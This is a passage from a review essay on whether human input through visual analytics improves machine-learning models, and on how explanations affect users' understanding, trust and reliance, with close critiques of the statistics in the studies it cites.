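The 12-image lead over CART with the skewed set is the strongest result. If the two trees disagreed on 30 images, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. However, this is the largest lead in six comparisons, so luck is more likely to have inflated it. The hand-built tree also classified one more image correctly when 60% of the bubble charts were missing from its training data than when all were included. Missing data can't have made the tree better, so at least this difference must come from chance, a different random division of the images, or practice.

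Practice could have affected the results because one researcher built all three trees from the same collection. By the third tree, the researcher had seen many of the images and knew which features tended to work, whereas C4.5 and CART started from scratch each time. Tam and colleagues also describe plotting all 196 images, coloured by type, while developing the method, so the researcher may have seen some test images before building the trees. Another researcher might have done better or worse, but a study of one person can't show by how much.

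The researcher also used C4.5's rankings, so the comparison tested whether a person can improve on C4.5's suggestions, not whether a person working alone does better than a program. That is the more useful question for visual analytics, but both programs were weak baselines because each builds a single tree, and methods that combine many trees were well established by 2016. A program could also do some of what the researcher did, such as placing cuts at midpoints or considering two questions at a time. For the skewed data, an analyst who knew that the four types were equally common could have told a program to count each remaining bubble chart about 2.4 times. This would also use human knowledge, but the analyst could supply it in a few seconds without visualising the data.

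The knowledge about smiles and circles is harder to replace, and it can be used outside a hand-built tree. Tam and colleagues report that a later project used insights from the work on facial expressions to improve six automatic methods.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

Tam and colleagues also try to calculate how much more the researcher knew than the program. They call this extra knowledge "soft knowledge", meaning knowledge that is neither well defined nor available to the program. For the facial expressions, they start with 7.4 billion people, each with four expressions in five variations. That makes 148 billion possible videos. If all are equally likely, identifying one takes

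$$\log_2(148\times 10^9)\approx 37.1\ \text{bits}$$

The 68 training videos are a tiny fraction of these possibilities. Multiplying 37.1 by that fraction gives 0.000000017 bits of "known information". Assuming half of this remains after the software reduces the videos to features and groups their values, the program has 0.0000000085 bits.

The researcher can remember the expressions of perhaps 200 acquaintances, which adds 4,000 imagined videos and raises the total to about 0.000001 bits. The researcher can also imagine at least one version of each expression on any given face. Tam and colleagues count this as knowing 29.6 billion videos, a fifth of all the possible videos. They therefore credit the researcher with 7.4 bits, 871 million times as much as the program has.

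Nearly all of this ratio comes from the last assumption. Without it, the researcher would have about 120 times as much information as the program. The unit is also unusual, because in standard information theory, learning that a video belongs to a particular fifth of the possibilities provides $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, not a fifth of 37.1. The calculation also counts the researcher's ability to imagine a stranger's smile as information, whether or not the imagined smile looks like the real one.

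They also estimate the information in decisions. If an axis has 100 places for a cut, choosing two cuts resolves 13.3 bits of uncertainty. This number measures how many options there were, not whether the person chose well, so choosing both cuts at random would give the same result.

Tam and colleagues acknowledge that analysts don't necessarily use the knowledge they have, and that using it takes effort. Their list of what people know that a program doesn't is still helpful, because it suggests what to look for in an experiment. But the figures in bits don't predict how much more accurate a hand-built tree should be, so they can't support the claim that such a tree is more accurate.

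### Health workers editing a diabetes dataset

In a larger experiment, reported in *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 health workers to improve a model that predicts diabetes from the Pima records, which contain impossible zeros. All were volunteers from the network of one Slovenian university, and most were under 30. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it was right for 80% of test patients.

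Each participant saw one of three dashboards. The first showed the training data, including the distribution of each feature, extreme values and an overall quality score. The second showed the model's most important features and some decision rules that approximated the model. The third combined both. All participants could remove features, restrict the range of patients used for training, or let the software correct problems such as outliers and unequal class sizes. They had 15 minutes to raise the accuracy shown on the screen as much as they could, and were told to return to their best version at the end.

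According to the paper, 88.8% of participants in the combined group raised the model's accuracy, compared with 59.25% of those who saw only the data dashboard and 40% of those who saw only the model dashboard. The difference between the two single-dashboard groups was not statistically significant, but according to the paper the combined group did significantly better than either.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. The paper lists 25 people in the data group, 27 in the model group and 18 in the combined group. The combined group's 88.9% matches 16 of 18 people, but no whole number of people gives the data group's 59.25% or the model group's 40%. Since 16 of 27 is 59.26% and 10 of 25 is 40%, the paper probably swapped the sizes or results of the data and model groups. It also reports the same workload test result for the data group in the text and for the model group in a table.

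If the results are swapped, the model dashboard did better, which would count against the claim that seeing information about the data is more useful than seeing information about the model. The paper also gives a *p*-value of 0.004 for the comparison between the combined and data groups, but the test statistic printed beside it implies a value of about 0.04 with the listed group sizes, or 0.02 with the sizes swapped, before any correction for ties. Both are above the significance threshold of 0.0167, which the researchers had set because they made three comparisons.

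The combined group was also the smallest. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people, assigned them to the dashboards at random, and excluded 22 who didn't finish the task or the questionnaire. If the groups were about equal at the start, the combined group lost around 13 of its 31 members, while the others lost about 4 and 6. People in the combined group found the task significantly more demanding, so the less persistent ones may have dropped out, leaving people who might have done well with any dashboard.

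Even if the combined dashboard was better, the study doesn't show that the participants' models were. The accuracy shown on screen was measured on the test data, so many people could have raised it by luck. If a random change has a 40% chance of raising the score, someone who tries five independent changes and keeps the best has a 92% chance of raising it. A count of how many people succeeded also doesn't show how much they raised the score. Nobody tested the final models on patients whose data hadn't been used to select them.

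The combined group's changes raised the score more often than the other groups' changes did. When participants edited the data themselves, 75% of changes in the combined group raised the score, compared with 64% in the data group and 46% in the model group. When the software made the corrections, the figures were 59%, 43% and 34%. This suggests that participants weren't choosing changes completely at random, although they could have noticed which kind of change raised the test score and repeated it without knowing anything about diabetes.

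The study had no group without explanations and no group in which a program searched for the best settings by itself, so it compares three ways of informing people but doesn't show whether a clinic should involve them. Interviews with 30 other health workers suggest what they could contribute. One saw the many zeros and guessed that the fault lay in the records, not the patients. That observation could lead to a real improvement in the data, but any later model would share the improvement, and one person needs to make it only once.

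### Forecasting films before they open

PNNL's *VAST Challenge 2013* (2013) describes a contest that asked teams to use interactive visualization to predict how much upcoming films would earn on their opening weekend and how viewers would rate them. Teams had to submit their forecasts before the films opened, which avoided the problem of reused test data.

*Predictive Visual Analytics* (El-Assady, Jentner and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems entered in a competition. In the first, neural networks predicted a film's rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, from the past work of its actors, director and producers. The user could discard old films that no longer seemed relevant, rank the cast by importance, and finally adjust the forecast, but only within the range over which the networks' predictions differed.

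The mean squared error was 0.74 without the user's input and 0.61 with it, so the typical error fell from about 0.86 to 0.78 rating points. El-Assady and colleagues attribute the improvement to background knowledge that a model trained only on past casts cannot learn, such as which other films or events would compete for people's attention that weekend.

The second system relied more on the user, who searched for comparable films and people and decided how much weight each should get. The forecast was the weighted average of their ratings. The software hid it until users had finished, to keep them from fixing on a number too early. Four students who knew a lot about films spent about half an hour on each prediction and had an error of 0.47. This can't be compared directly with the 0.61, because four people used the second system and its design was also different. The reported errors cover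 only films from June and July 2013, so a few surprising films could account for much of the difference.

Lu, Wang and Maciejewski (2014), in *Business Intelligence from Social Media*, describe another entry, which started from a linear model of opening-weekend revenue in dollars:

$$4{,}900+4{,}462\times(\text{tweets per day})+230{,}000\times(\text{budget in millions})$$

The model would forecast revenue of $31.9 million for a film with a budget of $100 million and 2,000 tweets a day. It explained only about 60% of the variation in revenue, so the analysts had a lot of room to improve on its forecasts.

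They did this mainly with two displays. One showed an estimate of how much people would spend on new films that weekend, based on recent weekends and the assumption that a film's revenue halves every week. If the linear model forecast a total of $80 million for two new films, but the estimate for new films was only $60 million, at least one of the forecasts was probably too high. The other display showed similar films and whether the model had overestimated or underestimated their revenue.

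The analysts' forecasts were more accurate than the linear model's during the contest. Lu, Wang and Maciejewski say that this "merely" supports the hypothesis that visual analytics helps, and ask for more studies. Their caution is justified, because a program could do much of what the analysts did. It could scale the forecasts down to fit a total, or raise the forecast for an animated film if the forecasts for the last five had been too low.

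Better data might also have helped more than better judgement. The contest restricted which data teams could use, so the analysts were partly making up for excluded information. Lu, Wang and Maciejewski cite a model that included the number of cinemas showing each film and explained over 90% of the variation.

*Integrating Predictive Analytics and Social Media* (Lu, Krüger and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up system that lets users choose among 119 features from several sources. The database had about 2,000 films, but only 112 of them had Twitter data, so a user who adds a Twitter feature gives up nearly 95% of the training examples. The interface shows this trade-off directly. Someone who knows films may have a view on whether old films still help predict how new ones will do, but cross-validation can often answer that question without their input.

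In TimeFork, which Badam, Zhao and colleagues presented in 2016, the analyst and the model take turns forecasting several related series, such as share prices. The analyst sketches how one price will move, the model predicts the others from that sketch, and the analyst accepts or changes the result. In a stock-market game, people did better with TimeFork than with manual or automatic predictions alone. Both comparisons are needed to show that combining the two helps. But success in such a game depends on which period of prices it covers and how good the automatic forecasts were.

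People don't always improve a forecast by adjusting it. The 2017 survey by Lu and colleagues cites an experiment with financial rewards in which participants could adjust an imperfect algorithm's output and often made it worse. The contest's teams had two advantages over these participants. They had built tools to show them relevant evidence, and they learned the true result after every submission.

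### How often developers measure the effect

These studies are better than most of the evidence in the field. Lu and colleagues found that 18 of the 72 systems they surveyed included a validation step, and some of these validations compared the system with an alternative. Heimerl and colleagues, for example, found that their classifier with analyst-chosen training examples did better on separate test documents than the two other versions they tried. But a developer can also validate a system by reporting, say, 85% accuracy on held-out data, without measuring how accurate the model would have been with no analyst.

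Subramonyam and Hullman looked more closely at what happened after people used a system. In 27 of the 52 papers they examined, someone acted on what they had seen, for example by correcting labels or removing a layer from a neural network. In 12 of these 27, only the developers did so, as part of an example they had designed. Of all 52 papers, 19 described or measured how an action affected the model, and the rest, more than 60%, gave no concrete evidence of an effect.

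The evidence in those 19 papers is also weaker than it looks, because developers choose which examples to publish. Suppose a tool has no real effect, so that each attempt to improve a model is as likely to raise its measured accuracy as to lower it. A developer who makes three attempts has a 7 in 8 chance of seeing accuracy rise at least once. Subramonyam and Hullman note that papers usually present one to three examples and rarely explain how they were chosen. They describe this as an existence proof, which shows that a tool can help at least once. To support the claim that a tool improves models, researchers would need many cases and a comparison with what experts would do without the tool.

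The review covered only 52 of the 76 papers that met its criteria, and left out papers that didn't describe how the tool could change a model. If anything, this should make the field look better at measuring improvements than it is, since researchers who describe how to change a model have more reason to report whether the change worked.

The "unequivocal evidence" that Xing and colleagues claim doesn't fill this gap, because they recorded 24 properties of each system but not whether the model became more accurate. They also extend a theoretical argument by Tam and colleagues (the two papers share an author). In this argument, developing a model is a search through an enormous number of possible programs, and people narrow the search when they choose a method, a structure or a set of features. Charts help them choose because a chart preserves more information than a few summary statistics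 but takes much less time to read than the raw data. Xing and colleagues accept that narrowing the search can also exclude the best models. The argument therefore explains how human input could help or harm accuracy, but measurements are needed to find out which happens more often.

The strongest measurement so far comes from a product-review experiment by Daee and colleagues, in which human input lowered the error on several thousand other reviews by 5% to 7%. However, the participants judged ordinary words, and the interface used sliders rather than elaborate charts.

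### Competition from automated modelling

Almost all these comparisons used automatic methods that are now out of date. An analyst today competes with tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained on millions of artificial datasets (*Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, 2025). On classification tasks with up to 10,000 cases, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods after four hours of tuning.

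This affects the argument that people help most when data are scarce. Sixty training images are too few for C4.5 to separate the useful features from those among the 222 that only look useful by chance. A person can draw on experience from outside the dataset, and a foundation model can draw on its earlier training, which covered a huge number of tables in which some features mattered and others were noise. That training didn't cover what a bubble chart looks like, but the model may not need that information. Running it on the same images would show how much of the researcher's advantage remains.

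Many steering interfaces also require a model that people can read and edit, which can mean starting with a less accurate one. On the TabArena leaderboard, an analyst would have to reduce the error of an explainable boosting machine by an average of 21% to match the best method for each dataset. The gain in the product-review experiment was 5% to 7%. The two figures come from different tasks and measure error differently, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that choosing a model for its editability can lose more accuracy than the editing gains. On datasets where the simple and complex models are about equally good, choosing the simple one loses little or no accuracy.

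Analysts can also change the data by correcting labels, converting wrong units or constructing new features, and then train any model on the result. Language models can construct features too. In 2023 Hollmann, Müller and Hutter introduced CAAFE, in which a language model reads a description of a dataset and its columns and writes code for new features. The software keeps a feature only if it improves performance in cross-validation. CAAFE raised the average AUC on 14 datasets from 0.798 to 0.822. In *LLM-FE* (2025), Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy extended the idea to a longer search, in which the language model receives feedback on how well its earlier features worked and uses it to propose better ones.

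A language model can supply textbook knowledge, for example that body mass index can be calculated from height and weight, that a blood pressure of zero is impossible, and that doctors prescribe metformin for diabetes. The clinic's specialist no longer has to enter these facts through an interface. Someone still has to describe the data clearly to the model, since it can't recognise metformin in a column called "rx_07".

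AI agents go further and do the whole job of cleaning data, writing code and comparing models. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested such agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Their best agent would have won a medal in 47.7% of attempts, compared with 39.6% for the previous best agent. The human competitors were often experienced modellers who had weeks to work, and agents have improved a great deal since the study. The agents chose among their own models by validation score, and sometimes passed over a model that would have done better on the final test. Human analysts can overfit in the same way, and an agent can try far more versions in an hour.

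Xing and colleagues point out that automatic search brings new settings that somebody has to choose, but an agent can choose many of these too. A better argument for human input is that some relevant information isn't in the data, the description or any textbook.

### Knowledge that the records lack

Some of this knowledge is about how the records were made. In the health survey that Bin Tareaf and colleagues used, for example, two features that probably resulted from heart disease raised every method's AUC. An agent told to maximise AUC has a reason to keep both features, and testing on held-out data from the same survey can't reveal the mistake. A person who removes them lowers the measured AUC but improves the model's predictions in practice. A language model could also remove such features in obvious cases if instructed to. But only a clinic's staff may know that one of its doctors orders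 a particular blood test just after diagnosing diabetes and enters both under the same date.

Other facts concern the future. Suppose the clinic is about to start examining employees at local offices, and its director expects 6% of them to develop diabetes, compared with 12% of the old patients. A model trained on the old records will overstate their risk. If people who will develop diabetes otherwise look the same in both groups, and so do people who won't, the software can correct each prediction by multiplying its odds:

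$$\frac{p_{new}}{1-p_{new}}=\frac{p_{old}}{1-p_{old}}\times\frac{0.06/0.94}{0.12/0.88}$$

The last fraction is 0.47, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes about 10.5%. Searching the old records could not have produced this correction. The people who forecast film ratings had the same kind of advantage when they knew about an event on the opening weekend.

In both cases, the person contributes a fact that can be stated in a sentence. They don't need a display of 222 axes to enter it, though a chart may have led them to think of it. For example, the director may remember the office programme only after seeing that the new patients are younger than the old ones. An interface could therefore improve a model by prompting people to mention what they know, even if software makes all the resulting changes.

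The clinic could test whether this happens often enough to matter by giving several analysts the same records and the same AI agent. Half of the analysts would use the interactive displays, and the others would only type instructions. The agent would also produce a third set of models alone, with a written description of the data. All the models would then predict outcomes for the same new patients. Suppose the agent's model is right for 80% of them, an analyst's version is right for 83%, and the two differ on 10% of patients. An 80% chance of detecting the three-point difference in accuracy would require about 870 patients. Each group of analysts would also need more than one member, because otherwise the result could depend on the individual analyst.

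## Effects on users' understanding, trust and reliance

A display may help people use a model even if it doesn't make the model more accurate. If a doctor can see why the model gives a patient a 50% risk, they might follow the prediction when it is sound and overrule it when it isn't. Developers often support such claims by showing that users understood the display or trusted the model, but users can do both and still make bad decisions.

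### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowing how the model gets from features to predictions | Asking people to predict the model's output or name its most important feature |
| Trust | Believing that the model is accurate and being willing to depend on it | Ratings of statements such as "This model is accurate" |
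| Appropriate reliance | Accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones | The shares of right and wrong predictions that people accept |
| Decision quality | Making good final decisions | Accuracy, average error or total cost |

*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is what people report, from reliance, which is what they do. Studies of understanding also often depend on self-reports. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user studies, many of which used questionnaires about how understandable people found an explanation, but people can misjudge how well they understood it.

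Suppose the clinic's doctors review 100 yes/no predictions, of which 80 are right. A doctor who rejects a wrong prediction makes the correct decision.

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82 |

The explanations raise the doctors' agreement with the model from 82 to 94 cases but do not improve their decisions. A researcher who measured only agreement might mistake this for a success.

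When the prediction is a number, researchers often measure how far a person's final estimate is from it. This can't distinguish someone who followed the model from someone who already agreed with it, so some studies also ask for an estimate beforehand. If a person first estimates $u_1$, sees the model's prediction *m* and then settles on $u_2$, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

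A doctor who estimates a risk of 20%, sees a prediction of 50% and settles on 35% has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight measures how much the prediction influenced the doctor, but not whether that influence was justified.

### Understanding and trust in a biased model

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman and colleagues tested whether people who understand a model better also trust it more. They ran 11 online surveys with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person answered questions about seven explanations of loan recommendations.

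The recommendations came from a black-box model that was trained on US census records and used people's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One of the seven explanations compared a man and a woman who were alike except for their sex, and only one of them got the loan.

In the first six surveys, 438 people saw explanations in the style of five tools: LIME, SHAP, ELI5, Anchors and a fifth that draws curves for single cases. SHAP has two displays, called waterfall and force plots. ELI5 lists each feature's contribution in a coloured table, and Anchors gives if-then rules under which the prediction would stay the same.

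Participants answered comprehension questions about whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features counted for or against approval. The questions on perceived bias covered whether the model was fair and whether it used discriminatory or unnecessary features. The trust questions covered the model's accuracy and training data, and participants' willingness to let it decide about loans for themselves and others. The table shows the average total scores.

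| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Single-case curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the model much better when the display stated the size and direction of each feature's effect than when they had to infer them. Their judgements of their own understanding had a correlation of only 0.33 with their comprehension scores.

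People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28), with comprehension accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust. Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to divide this association into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable, perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Someone with ten extra points of comprehension would have about 6.3 fewer points of trust because they perceived more bias. The direct part was an increase of half a point, which could easily be due to chance.

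This analysis assumes that comprehension affects perceived bias, which then affects trust. But people who already distrust a model may also look harder for bias, so the researchers ran three experiments to test cause and effect.

### Three tests of causation

In each experiment, two groups saw versions that differed in one respect. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
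|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the single-case curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Making bias less noticeable in the display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, one group could hover over the curves to see the model's output and each feature's contribution. This improved comprehension, increased perceived bias and lowered trust, as the mediation analysis had predicted.

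For the second experiment, the researchers trained a model to recommend loans at similar rates for men and women, and for younger and older people. This model was right in 79.0% of cases, and the original in 81.4%. With the same high-comprehension display, people saw less bias in the new model than in the original, and trusted it more.

In the third experiment, both groups saw the same original, biased model. One group's display included extra single-case curves, while the other's was simpler and had no axes. The group that saw the extra curves perceived less bias and had more trust.

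Self-interest may partly explain the results of the second experiment. People trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, or to refuse them one for good reason. This difference was 1.26 standard deviations, larger than any effect in the table. About half the participants were women, and the fairer model was more likely to lend to women. Some people still considered the fairer model discriminatory because its features included sex and age.

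None of the experiments varied how well people understood a fair model, so the results don't show that understanding lowers trust in general. People who find no fault in a model may well trust it more.

### Why lower trust was the right response

The people who lost trust in the biased model had learned that it treated applicants differently because of their sex, which was a good reason not to let it make decisions about loans. They could distrust it without believing that it was inaccurate, and the fairer model earned more trust despite being slightly less accurate. However, the trust score combines accuracy with willingness to use the model, so some people may also have underestimated how often the biased model was right.

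The third experiment shows why a developer shouldn't choose a display by its trust score. Doing so would favour the version in which fewer people noticed the bias, as well as the single-case curves in the first comparison, which had the highest trust and nearly the lowest comprehension. Trust rises both when the model is made fairer and when the display hides its bias, but in the second case the model still turns down the same women.

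Lower trust can also be right for only some cases. If a display shows the clinic's doctors that the model doesn't use parental diabetes, they should be more doubtful about its predictions for patients under 40, for whom parental diabetes matters most. Their trust in its predictions for older patients needn't change, and a single trust score wouldn't show this difference.

### Transparent models and missed errors

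*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences in behaviour.

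In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than those with the eight-feature black box. But on ten ordinary apartments, they didn't follow the predictions any more closely. Doing so would have helped, because participants' own adjustments made their estimates less accurate on average.

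The test also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who saw the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who didn't, even though the formula showed what caused it. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices reduced to a tenth of those in the first, gave similar results.

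In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. Seeing the formula afterwards did not significantly change how much they corrected the overestimate. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, half of whom saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again reduced people's corrections when there was no message, but had no significant effect when there was one. Even with the message, a smaller effect may have remained, since the *p*-value was 0.10 for an even stranger apartment (three bathrooms in 350 square feet).

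The participants were laypeople working with one simple model, and the apartment with three bathrooms had no true price. Transparency can still help people find errors. The researchers used the formula to work out which apartments the model would overprice. It helped them because they were looking for a fault, whereas the participants were making a series of estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first and warning them about unusual cases. The clinic could warn doctors when few patients in the training data resemble the one in front of them.

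### Data scientists and explanation plots

Professionals looking for faults can miss them too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received census data, a model that predicted whether a person had a high income, and plots from either an additive model or SHAP. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age.

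Four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants found two or three of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did and were no more likely to mention a suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model on the "ready" side of the scale.

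Only 5.6% of people accurately described the score axis in the plot of a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half didn't understand the axes at all. People who saw the additive model's plots read them more accurately and with less mental effort than people who saw SHAP plots, but the two groups saw different models as well as different plots.

Some participants said they would use the model because its performance figures looked good. But if the test data contain the same false ages, being 38 will also help the model identify high earners in those data, making its score misleadingly high. The plot could reveal this fault, but most people who looked at it didn't ask why 38-year-olds were so well paid.

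### Accepting wrong predictions

Explanations can also make wrong predictions more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people three tasks on which an AI was about as accurate as they were. People who had the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't increase this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

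Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found a benefit only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people alone and the best human-AI team. Then, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often tends to improve their accuracy, even if they are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Over-reliance appeared again in a study of process monitoring, which predicts how an ongoing business process will end. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 179 people to judge four loan applications, first with only the model's prediction and then with an explanation. Two of the four predictions were wrong. The model was 85% accurate, but some people were told it was 96% accurate and others 63%.

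On average, participants agreed with the model about three times, although only two of its predictions were right. Before seeing an explanation, people in the 96% group made about 2.0 correct decisions and people in the 63% group about 2.3. Chae and colleagues suggest that the 96% group trusted the model too readily. But the two groups agreed with it equally often, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the difference. If every decision was a yes or no, the averages imply that the 96% group accepted 83% of the right predictions and 81% of the wrong ones. The 63% group accepted 90% and 75%, so it was somewhat better at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones.

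The study compared three styles of explanation: lists of important features, if-then rules, and counterfactuals, which showed what changes to the application would change the prediction. Only the counterfactual style significantly improved decisions, though people liked it least. Most of the improvement came from the 63% group, whose average rose from 2.39 correct decisions to 2.84.

However, the figures for this group are inconsistent. A person who agrees with a wrong prediction cannot also decide correctly, so with two right and two wrong predictions, a person's agreements and correct decisions can add up to at most 6. The reported averages after the counterfactual explanation are 3.48 and 2.84, which add up to 6.32. At least one of them must be wrong or measured differently from the paper's description, so this is weak evidence that counterfactual explanations help.

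### Correcting the model's concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. For a photograph of a skin condition, it first predicts concepts that doctors recognise, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then bases its diagnosis on these alone. If it wrongly detects scale, a doctor can correct this with a slider, which updates the diagnosis.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor diagnosed ten images, and the model diagnosed 70% of them correctly. Doctors agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they did not use the sliders, but agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6% of the time on the 32 occasions when they did.

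Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped doctors match their trust to the model's accuracy, because the 65.6% agreement rate is close to the model's 70% accuracy. This doesn't follow, since a doctor could agree with 70% of the diagnoses and still accept many of the wrong ones. Doctors probably also used the sliders mainly when they already doubted the model. Those who used them were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who never did.

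Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. They agreed with the model more often in games where they used the sliders (86.7% compared with 77.1%), but their moves weren't significantly better, which the researchers see as a sign of over-trust. People made better moves when shown the model's concepts than when shown only its suggestion, but the evidence is weak because the one-tailed *p*-value was 0.042 and the study made many comparisons.

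Corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's final prediction. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 slider changes altered the diagnosis. The model had learned its own way of weighing the concepts, which the sliders did not let doctors change.

### How much an explanation could help

When explanations fail to improve decisions, people may have misused them, or there may have been little to gain in the first place. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose estimating the possible gain before testing an explanation on real users. They imagine an ideal user who knows how likely each outcome is given any piece of information, and who always makes the best decision. With information *V*, this user's average score is

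$$R_V=E_v\Bigl[\max_a E\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where *u(a,s)* is the score for taking action *a* when the truth is *s*. The researchers compare the ideal user's score with the full record and with no information about the case. The difference is the most that better use of the record could add.

The clinic's two-feature model divides patients into four equally large groups, with risks of 10% (neither feature), 20% (only a high body mass index), 40% (only high blood sugar) and 70% (both). Suppose these risks are correct, and doctors without an explanation predict diabetes for everyone with high blood sugar. A decision scores 1 if it correctly predicts whether the patient will develop diabetes and 0 otherwise.

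| Information given to the ideal user | Best decision | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | "No" for everyone | 65% |
| The doctors' decisions | The same as the doctors | 70% |
| The full record | "Yes" only for patients with both features | 75% |

The record could improve the doctors' accuracy by 10 percentage points, and they have already gained five of them. An explanation that only points out high blood sugar wouldn't help, because they already use that information. One that also draws attention to body mass index could help them gain the other five. If it raises real doctors' accuracy from 70% to 72%, they have gained two of those five, and the clinic would know that the explanation could be better or that the doctors need practice with it.

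Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot help an ideal user who already has the full record, because the software computes it from the record and the prediction. It can help only people who don't make full use of the information they have. Doctors may also know things that the record leaves out, so the researchers test whether the ideal user does better with the record and the doctors' decisions than with the record alone.

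They applied the method to two tasks from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations contained little information that people's decisions didn't already reflect. The measured effects of the explanations on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. In another older study, people had to detect fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

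But highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, even though random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake. Perhaps they made people read more carefully. The method can therefore identify tasks where explanations have little room to help, but it doesn't predict how much people will benefit where there is room. Its tests so far have also been easy, because the results of both studies were already known. According to a meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite, explanations generally haven't led to significantly better decisions, so it would still be useful to rule out unpromising tasks early. The clinic would need only old records and a small trial of doctors working without explanations to do this.

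### Novices and experts

Of the 79 studies in the review by Peixoto and colleagues, 29 tested domain experts, 33 tested non-experts and 17 tested both technical and non-technical users. Experts tended to want more detail and to check whether an explanation was accurate. Non-experts tended to prefer simpler explanations and could find technical ones confusing.

Experience with machine learning seems to help people read the plots. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced participants read them more accurately and rated the model as less ready. The paper also reports a strong correlation between experience and lower confidence in both the explanations and the model, but the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. There were also clear exceptions, including a participant with two months' experience who worried about the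 spike in income in the late thirties and one with four years' experience who saw no red flags in plots with rearranged names.

Knowing the subject and knowing how to read charts are different kinds of expertise. A diabetes specialist may notice a medically absurd curve that a data scientist misses, but may misread the axis that the data scientist reads correctly. The studies here don't show which kind of expertise matters more. Furby and colleagues tested both doctors and laypeople, but gave them different tasks and models. A fair comparison would give both groups the same predictions and display, and count how many wrong predictions each group accepted.

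Visual explanations also exclude some users, whatever their expertise. Peixoto and colleagues found that only one of the 79 studies reported including people with impaired vision, and it gave few details about them. In their own preliminary work, people with sight loss found simplified explanations easier to understand than detailed ones.

### Static and interactive displays

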